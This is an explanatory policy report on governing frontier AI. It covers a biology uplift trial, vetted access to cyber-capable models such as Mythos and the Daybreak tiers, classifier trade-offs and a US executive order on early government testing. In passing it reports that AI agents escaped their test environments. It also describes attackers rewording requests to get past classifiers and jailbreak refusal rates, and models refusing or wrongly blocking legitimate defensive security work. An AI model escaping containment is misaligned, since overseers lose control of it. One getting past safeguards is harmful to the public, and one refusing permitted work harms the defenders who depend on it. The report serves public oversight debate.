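# Safeguards and public oversight for frontier AI under national security competition

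## What governments are trying to balance

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. A single model can draft a contract, write software and plan a laboratory experiment, and its developer may not know everything it can do until people start using it. Early AI laws dealt mostly with particular uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. Governments have since turned to the models themselves, because some of the models' newer abilities matter for national security.

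Frontier AI has no settled definition, and each law sets its own threshold. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model at the time, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The comparison is a little unfair because a final run is only part of a model's cost, but a fixed threshold can still become outdated. Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency set and update the definition, which is faster than passing a new law but gives more power to unelected officials.

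### Skills that serve attack and defence

When a model finds a flaw in a web server, the company that runs the server can repair the flaw, and an intruder can use it to break in. Both start the same way, by reading the code, guessing where it fails and writing a small program that proves the guess.

Biology has the same problem. Molecular cloning, which means assembling pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria, is routine in medical research, but it is also a step in building a virus from its genetic sequence. OpenAI claimed in *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) that GPT-5 had made one cloning protocol 79 times more efficient. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the research institute RAND, works on the misuse of such tools, but in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) she also describes the hope that they will lead to faster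 cures for cancer and Alzheimer's. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government money to speed up the discovery of medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

So a blanket ban on answering questions about viruses or software flaws would also disarm vaccine researchers and security teams.

### Risk, advantage and openness

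Governments want fewer attacks and accidents, and they want their own companies, scientists and armed forces to have the best models before rivals do. Democratic governments also owe the public enough information to judge their decisions. These aims conflict. Holding a model back for testing costs its maker sales and may help a competitor abroad. Publishing the tests in full can show attackers what works, but keeping them secret leaves everyone else unable to check what officials say.

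Axios' *AI+ Government* (June 2026) described a "shadow AI policy" in the United States, where an administration that had promised to stay out of the industry's way was intervening company by company, with few published standards. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that abruptly cutting foreigners off from the best American models undercut the administration's own programme for exporting American AI. Officials had acted in the name of security, but they gave up some national advantage, and companies could not look up the rule that applied to them.

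### The proportionality test

Courts often use a four-step test to review limits on people's rights. The test also applies well to restrictions on AI models, with separate evidence needed for each step.

1. **The restriction serves a real and legitimate aim.** This takes evidence that the danger exists and that the model in question adds to it.
2. **It works.** Here the evidence is how often determined users get round the restriction, and whether they can simply switch to another model.
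3. **No less restrictive measure would work as well.** A government that wants to withhold a model should be able to show why it would not be enough to check users' identities, or to screen their requests with a classifier (a separate model that blocks dangerous ones).
4. **It protects more than it costs.** The costs include refused research questions, lost business and software flaws that defenders find later than they could have.

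Evidence for the third step is probably the hardest to get, because it takes a comparison with a measure that nobody adopted.

### Marginal risk and the biology trial

The first step depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other models, tools and public information. If a search engine would help an attacker just as much, restricting the model does not improve security, even if its answers look alarming. Measuring marginal risk requires comparing people who use the model with a control group who do not.

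*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Active Site, a Massachusetts nonprofit, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of transfer, but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The staff who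 judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Together the tasks imitated reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known sequence, with a virus that gene therapists use as a carrier. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference is well within chance. The data are consistent with AI multiplying the success rate by anything from 0.25 to 2.6.

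Hardly any participants finished, so the researchers also measured partial progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the controls, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 of 100 novices can do a task with the internet alone, the best guess is that 28 could do it with AI, but the true number might be as low as 15 or as high as 52.

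Most forecasters had expected AI to help more in the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records, who predicted completion rates of about 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Computer-based tests had also suggested that AI would help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. Being able to answer questions about a cell culture is evidently not enough to keep one alive. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

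Poor bench skills are only part of the explanation, though. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials for the cloning task had ordered the right ones. But many had ordered several DNA fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 ended up with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (about 41 percent) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice at a step that involves no bench work. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find a larger effect.

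No such trial seems to exist yet. As of early November 2026 there was no published randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models.

### What the trial can and cannot justify

The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not make beginners several times better at laboratory work, so a government that wanted to withdraw those models on that ground would have failed the first step of the proportionality test. But it is weak evidence that the models added nothing, because by the researchers' own calculation it had roughly a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also did not cover experts, buying materials or setting up a laboratory. The classifiers were off throughout, so the trial did not test whether they work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that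 authorised publication, although funders had no authority over the design.

The trial was also slow compared with the pace of model releases. A researcher who worked on the trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during that time. He proposes running a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release, but says this makes sense only where a release is reversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, but it can't do so once it has published the trained parameters.

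He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, because good classifiers take months to develop. RAND (2026) makes a similar case for its nine layers of defence against biological attack, which range from managed access to AI tools to screening customers who order biological materials. Some layers will take years to build, and a government that waits until the danger is undeniable will not have them in time. This argument seems right for safeguards that impose little burden if the danger never comes, but it is weaker for measures that take a useful model away from people now.

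### Four meanings of transparency

Officials and companies promise "transparency" for four rather different things, and they can deliver any one of them without the rest.

When a company publishes its safety policy, or a government publishes its criteria for restricting a model, outsiders can compare their conduct with those rules. To learn how dangerous a particular model is, outsiders also need published test results, with enough detail about the method for other scientists to dispute them. Publishing these results conflicts most sharply with security, because a detailed account of a dangerous ability can serve as instructions.

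Reporting incidents to officials avoids that conflict by keeping the details confidential. Winter and Bullock see this as its great advantage, because a company will tell an agency things it could not safely publish. The public learns nothing unless the agency later publishes a summary. Voluntary reporting now has a poor reputation. After several developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had escaped their test environments, LawAI (2026) quoted its head of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, who called such reports insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting with a power to investigate.

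Giving outside examiners access allows the most scrutiny. An auditor can assess whether a safety policy is sound and whether the company follows it. The reanalysis of the biology trial shows what access adds. Anyone who read only the published result would have believed that 56 people had the right DNA, and the error could be found only by checking the notebooks.

### From no federal rules to licensing

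At one end of the range, the national legislature passes no rules specific to frontier models. The industry writes its own standards, and ordinary law still applies, so breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, calls this "permissionless innovation". The best argument for it is that governments have often guessed wrong about where a technology will go. Winter and Bullock, who do not share the view, supply some of the best evidence for it. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. The hands-off treatment of the early internet looks much better in hindsight. Heavy regulation of nuclear power arguably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that clean energy would have prevented. Bad rules are also hard to remove. Ball argues, in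 the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, that premature rules could cause the outcomes people want to avoid. He opposed SB 1047 but supports SB 53, the later California law that mainly requires developers to publish their safety policies.

At the other end, licensing bars anyone from releasing a frontier model, or in strict versions even developing one, until a government office approves it, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. The best argument for licensing is that some harm is irreversible. Nobody can compensate the victims of a pandemic, and if the loss is large enough, even a small chance of it outweighs a large and likely benefit. The developer also knows far more about its model than anyone else, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. Good evidence also takes time to gather. If a trial takes a year and a company releases a model within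 weeks of finishing it, then without licensing the model is always released before the trial's results are known. Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a war, so the risk of catastrophe is also an argument against licensing, and that research would continue in authoritarian states regardless.

Much of this dispute is about who has to prove what. The biology trial did not prove the model safe, since its interval runs up to 2.62, or dangerous, since the interval also runs down to 0.74. An office that required proof of safety would therefore block the model, while one that had to prove danger before acting would let it through.

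A middle path is anything between these ends, including government testing before release, early access for vetted users, temporary restrictions, incident reports, published safety plans and outside audits. A country can also change its position on this range without deciding to. Axios observed that the US Commerce Secretary in effect created a licensing regime when he imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, although Congress had passed no law to set one up.

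### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock propose that governments hold off on strict rules but immediately start building the capacity to make good ones. They call this approach radical optionality, and it rests on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real chance AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and will do so within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do. The third is that a technology this important to the military will come under some government oversight regardless. The fourth is that competent institutions take years to build, so governments that wait until the need is obvious will be too late.

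The practical programme is fairly modest. It includes confidential reports to a federal agency, protection for whistleblowers, more money for government testing, help for companies to protect their models from theft, and salaries that can attract engineers. It also favours "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met. Winter and Bullock describe the burden of one abandoned federal reporting rule as about five companies sending an email every few months, but this surely omits the work needed to prepare each email.

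The budget is the radical part. They would spend almost without limit, on the grounds that a 5 percent chance of helping the transition go well justifies a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. This is uncomfortably close to the reasoning they reject from advocates of licensing, in which enormous stakes outweigh every other number. They would reply that they are spending only taxpayers' money and leaving innovation alone. That is a real difference, as long as the reports and audits stay as light as promised.

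A second worry is that officials with new powers will find reasons to use them, or will turn them on political opponents. Winter and Bullock therefore leave wider emergency powers out of the programme. They point to the US Department of War, which in their view was abusing powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. Because confidential reporting helps officials more than the public, they pair it with published safety policies.

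The hardest question is when preparation should end. Winter and Bullock describe a point when dire risks to public safety are becoming apparent, but by RAND's argument it may then be too late to build the defences. Under another LawAI proposal, the legislature would pass a rule now that takes effect once software can check compliance cheaply and reliably, for example at no more than $10,000 per model and with error rates of at most one percent. In the drafters' example, an official must first declare that such software exists, and they acknowledge that an administration hostile to the rule could delay this for years.

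## Claude Mythos Preview and vetted access to cyber-capable models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The company claimed that Mythos could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026), the company attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

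Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software joined them. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Many of the new organisations worked in power, water, healthcare or communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

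### The case for a head start

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Once the maker learns of it, someone has to write a patch and users have to install it. Until they do, anyone else who finds the flaw can exploit it. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and can exploit it at once. If everyone got a powerful flaw-finding model on the same day, attackers would therefore probably benefit first, so Anthropic wanted defenders to start earlier.

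The value of vetted access depends on how long the lead lasts. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. Researchers conventionally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A six-month lead is therefore short but useful, with time for about two rounds of finding and fixing flaws.

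The plan must also pass the third step of the proportionality test, which is whether something less restrictive would have worked. Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a public release, and it was still saying so on 2 June. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public version that blocks cyber work useful to both attackers and defenders, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). The complete restriction therefore lasted about two months, which makes it much easier to defend than a permanent one. But outsiders had no way to judge whether the safeguards could have been ready sooner, or whether they were ready in June.

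### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 400 of them. The partners counted the flaws themselves, and outsiders cannot check the total while the details stay secret.

The figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, are more informative. Anthropic ran Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported how many flaws passed each stage of checking.

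| Stage, up to 22 May 2026 | Number | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 | Mythos Preview |
| Suspected high or critical flaws | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
| High or critical reports that people checked | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
| Real flaws among those | 1,587 | The same |
| Real flaws that were also high or critical | 1,094 | The same |
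| High or critical flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 | Maintainers or outside firms where they had rated the flaw, otherwise Claude |
| Patched | 75 | Public advisories for 65, Anthropic's own tracking for the rest |

About nine in ten of the checked reports were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic applied that 62 percent to all 6,202 reports and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection assumes the unchecked reports are as accurate as the checked ones, which may not be true if reviewers started with the most convincing. The six firms are separate companies but were working with Anthropic on its project, so their count is only partly independent.

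Some of the evidence is easier for outsiders to check. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The flaw now has a patch and an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. The comparison was not controlled, since the code had changed between versions and the effort may have too. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos could complete simulated attacks that earlier models had failed to complete.

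In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, called the data fishy and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Secrecy is reasonable for a flaw that still has no patch. His point about other models matters more for policy, because if public models find the same flaws, releasing Mythos adds little risk. Anthropic concedes that public models can already find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. Customers had also used Opus 4.7, a public Anthropic model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

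Schneier also complained that hardly anyone had patched anything, and he was close to right, since only 75 of 530 flaws had been patched. Anthropic had already said that the 90 days had barely begun and that some maintainers patch without announcing it. But it also admitted that volunteers could not keep up with the flaws being found during the head start. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

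### OpenAI's route to the same place

OpenAI announced its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, on 14 April, a week after Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February. Individuals could join by photographing a government ID, which the company Persona checked. Willison (2026) pointed out that the strongest tools still required a separate application. OpenAI was aiming for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, far more than Anthropic's 50 organisations.

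OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a request for a program that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a scanner that checks for the flaw. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a test server to try it on, but refuses to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, writes a tool for attacking the live website and tests it on a local server. OpenAI chose this example itself, but it shows that responsibility ends up with the approved users. The model can't reliably verify whether they have permission to attack the website, so OpenAI has to rely on them.

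In August, OpenAI brought these levels under a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose model without the outer layer of screening, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with ordinary access and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue, while the new GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. Removing the outer screening made almost no difference because the model itself had learned to refuse such requests, so OpenAI had to train a different model to serve penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems.

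Defenders had been asking for less-restricted models because they were running into high refusal rates from all the leading companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The release of GPT-6 Astra tested the scheme on a more capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, then released Astra in stages. A small group of "alpha testers" got the strongest cyber functions, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)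 reported that a limited set of Daybreak organisations got the model first, on 3 September, and that paying customers would get it within days. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the wait annoyed users and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

False alarms are probably the lasting drawback. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

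A later Daybreak Red model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed in November. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that it found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, and produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The article cautioned that independent verification was limited. Accounts of the repairs differ. International Business Times wrote that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, while The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying the trade site CyberScoop, wrote that all the flaws had patches. Proposed patches don't protect users until maintainers accept them. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per flaw, which is affordable for defenders and would be for criminals with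 the same model.

### Why a classifier is not enough

Both companies screen requests with classifiers, so in principle they could give everyone the same model and rely on the classifiers to stop attackers. But attackers are rare, which is a problem for this approach. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any company.

Suppose users send 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the malicious requests stops 99. If it also wrongly blocks 1 percent of the legitimate requests, it blocks 99,999 of them, or about 1,010 for every malicious request it stops. If engineers cut the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.1 percent, the classifier would still block about 10,000 legitimate requests to stop the same 99 malicious ones.

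Wrongful blocks fall mostly on defenders, because their requests look most like an attacker's. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 requests come from security professionals whose identity and work the company can verify, and the company exempts them from the classifier. The result then depends on how many of the 100 malicious requests come from the verified group, through a stolen account or a dishonest employee.

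| Illustrative scheme | Malicious requests stopped | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier screens everyone | 99 | 1 | about 100,000 |
| Verified users exempt, 1 malicious request among theirs | 98 | 2 | about 40,000 |
| Verified users exempt, 10 malicious requests among theirs | 89 | 11 | about 40,000 |

In the second row, the company avoids 60,000 wrongful blocks and misses one more malicious request. That looks like a good trade, although the attacker who gets through now has a model with fewer restrictions. In the third row, the company misses eleven times as many malicious requests as without tiers, so verification is worthwhile only if it keeps out nearly all attackers.

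The calculation also leaves out that an attacker whose request fails can reword it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A company can close an account after a few suspicious requests, but the attacker can open another unless accounts require proof of identity. The 99 percent figure may also be too high. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Those figures cover only the models' own refusals, and classifiers would catch some of the rest.

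Companies can also loosen their classifiers. SecurityWeek reported in July that Anthropic expected the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 to intervene about 85 percent less often than those on Fable 5. Users could search source code for flaws, but the classifiers still blocked penetration testing and exploit writing.

### One application, step by step

By October, Anthropic had a three-level scheme much like OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules in more detail than most such schemes publish. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming suspected flaws, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit writing but is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

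A company that makes hospital software, for example, might apply for Red Team Access so that its own testers can attack its product before criminals do. An administrator submits the company's legal name, address and registration number, along with their own photo ID and possibly a live selfie. The company must also prove it runs a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It names the testing team and its leader, shows that the testers are qualified, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also attests that it runs background checks, and that staff use company-controlled devices and log in by a method that resists phishing.

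Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though demand has slowed reviews. Defense Access reviews should take two days. Specialized Access has no target review time because Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

If Anthropic approves the company, up to 75 of its staff can use the models with fewer blocks. The limit for Specialized Access is 25. Staff can test the company's own products, but they need separate approval to test a customer's system. Some uses remain off limits at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline.

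Anthropic retains approved users' Mythos data for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and people review the requests that its automated monitoring flags. If an approved company gives more than 75 people access, all its teams lose their special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access for policy breaches at any time "in our sole discretion". Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the rules mention no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. This matters more as the programme grows, because a penetration-testing firm could lose much of its business through a decision that no court or regulator has reviewed, and the public would have no way of knowing whether Anthropic had treated it fairly.

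### The banks and governments that wanted access

Banks were among the first to worry about being left out. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and Bank of America had been in the programme from the start, according to an unnamed source in Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic*. In mid-April, Anthropic's head for the UK and northern Europe said British banks would get access within about a week. Antena 3's sources expected other European banks to follow within days or weeks. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have the model, to keep competition fair and to prevent its misuse.

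Finance officials were also alarmed. The News International's *Global banking crisis ahead?* reported that Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called Mythos an unknown threat, and that Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank warned of what would happen if it fell into the wrong hands. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked for a briefing through the Financial Stability Board, which brings together G20 regulators. Anthropic agreed to tell finance ministries and central banks about weaknesses Mythos had found, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*. This was a sensible compromise because regulators can act on a warning without having the model. The Decoder also reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to widen access for now.

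When access widened in June, the recipients included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Enterprise DNA, a less established source, listed 14 participating countries, including France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Ten days later, a US order suspended access to the models. When the order eased on 26 June, more than 100 American organisations were the first to regain access to the newer Mythos 5, as ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access*. An online guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, said that in September access to the next version was still limited to US organisations. If that is right, allied institutions lost access soon after receiving it and were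 still without it months later.

### Objections to vetted access

Allied governments can therefore reasonably complain that a European grid operator that wants Specialized Access has to pass a review in which the US government takes part. Anthropic would reply that most operators need only Defense Access, which has no such review. Defense Access helps with everyday protection, but operators that use it still depend on the US government, which has already shown that it can suspend the whole service.

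Small open-source maintainers can apply for Defense Access as individuals, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for groups that help them, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. The credits pay for computing, but the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down were short of time. The credits will help most if the groups use them to produce patches good enough for a volunteer to accept after a quick look.

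Nagel's worry about competition applies to firms of every kind. Defenders of giving the biggest software makers access first usually argue that a fix in their products protects everyone who uses them. This is convincing for Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but weaker for JPMorganChase, because fixes to its internal systems mostly protect the bank and its customers, while a smaller bank outside the group has to wait. The companies that choose the trusted partners also sell to them. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI has set aside $1 billion to subsidise public agencies and essential services with limited resources, which should help, though OpenAI decides who qualifies.

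Stealing a verified user's account may be easier than passing verification. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have physical security keys, and Anthropic is phasing out long-lived access keys. These measures make theft harder but don't protect against a dishonest employee. Anthropic also relies on the applicant's word for many of the controls. Since August, it has offered some customers a safer arrangement in which Mythos scans their code and they receive a list of flaws and suggested patches without giving the model instructions. This arrangement can still be misused, because anyone can copy open-source code and submit it for scanning, and a list of its flaws would help an attacker.

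Some researchers object that the restrictions mainly hurt defenders. They say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can run open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA, which cited TechCrunch. Whether they are right depends on how far those models lag behind the restricted ones. If the gap is small, a restriction delays defenders and barely slows attackers.

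Privacy is harder to fix, because the monitoring that catches misuse also records legitimate work. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the scheme to banks' checks on their customers, where unusual behaviour draws extra scrutiny. A penetration tester's normal work involves behaviour that looks unusual. The records may also describe weaknesses that a client has not yet repaired, which makes them worth stealing. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on infrastructure they control while its automated monitoring still runs. Until then, organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it, but independent researchers must accept the logging or go without access.

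## The US executive order on early government testing of frontier models

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided on their own who could use their restricted cyber models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets a developer give the US government a new model before any other outsider has it, and then choose the first outside users together with officials. Participation is formally voluntary, but critics on the left and the right have since called the arrangement a licensing system.

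### From the May draft to the signed order

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. Record of Record (2026), a little-known news site, reported that this version would have given federal agencies up to 90 days to examine a model in a voluntary review. Trump called off the signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order he signed twelve days later has a 30-day window.

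If the 90-day figure is right, shortening the review matters a great deal. Leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a 90-day review could have taken up most of a model's time at the frontier.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), covers testing. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system.

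Under clause 3(a), the agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at advanced cyber work, and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn results about its model that the public does not see.

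The benchmark covers only cyber skills. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

Clause 3(b) describes the voluntary framework, which has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the model in the meantime.
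3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30-day window for government access comes before the developer's partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. The order sets no length for the partners' own early access. Suppose a developer wants to launch on 1 October and give its partners two weeks. The partners would get the model on 17 September, and the government could have it from 18 August, about six weeks before the public.

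The order of these stages affects who benefits. While only the government has the model, hospitals and software companies cannot use it to find and repair flaws. The NSA both spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, and it can use a flaw it finds in those 30 days for either job. Section 3 contains no rule about which flaws the NSA must disclose.

Section 2 of the order provides part of an answer by creating a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which patches come first. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. The clearinghouse targets the right problem, since the maintainers in Anthropic's programme were receiving reports faster than they could fix the flaws. Patching can also go wrong. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* described a string of outages at banks, airlines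 and federal agencies caused by patches for flaws that AI had found.

Under clause 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called this the most important clause because it ended weeks of talk in Washington about an "FDA for AI". The Center also pointed out that a benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous is exactly what a mandatory system would need.

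Clause 3(c) means only that section 3 gives officials no power to license models. They can still use their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could challenge an agency's action under another law but could not win just by showing that officials had ignored clause 3(c).

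### A framework that few people have read

The administration met its deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). An official told Axios that the framework was unclassified, but that this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

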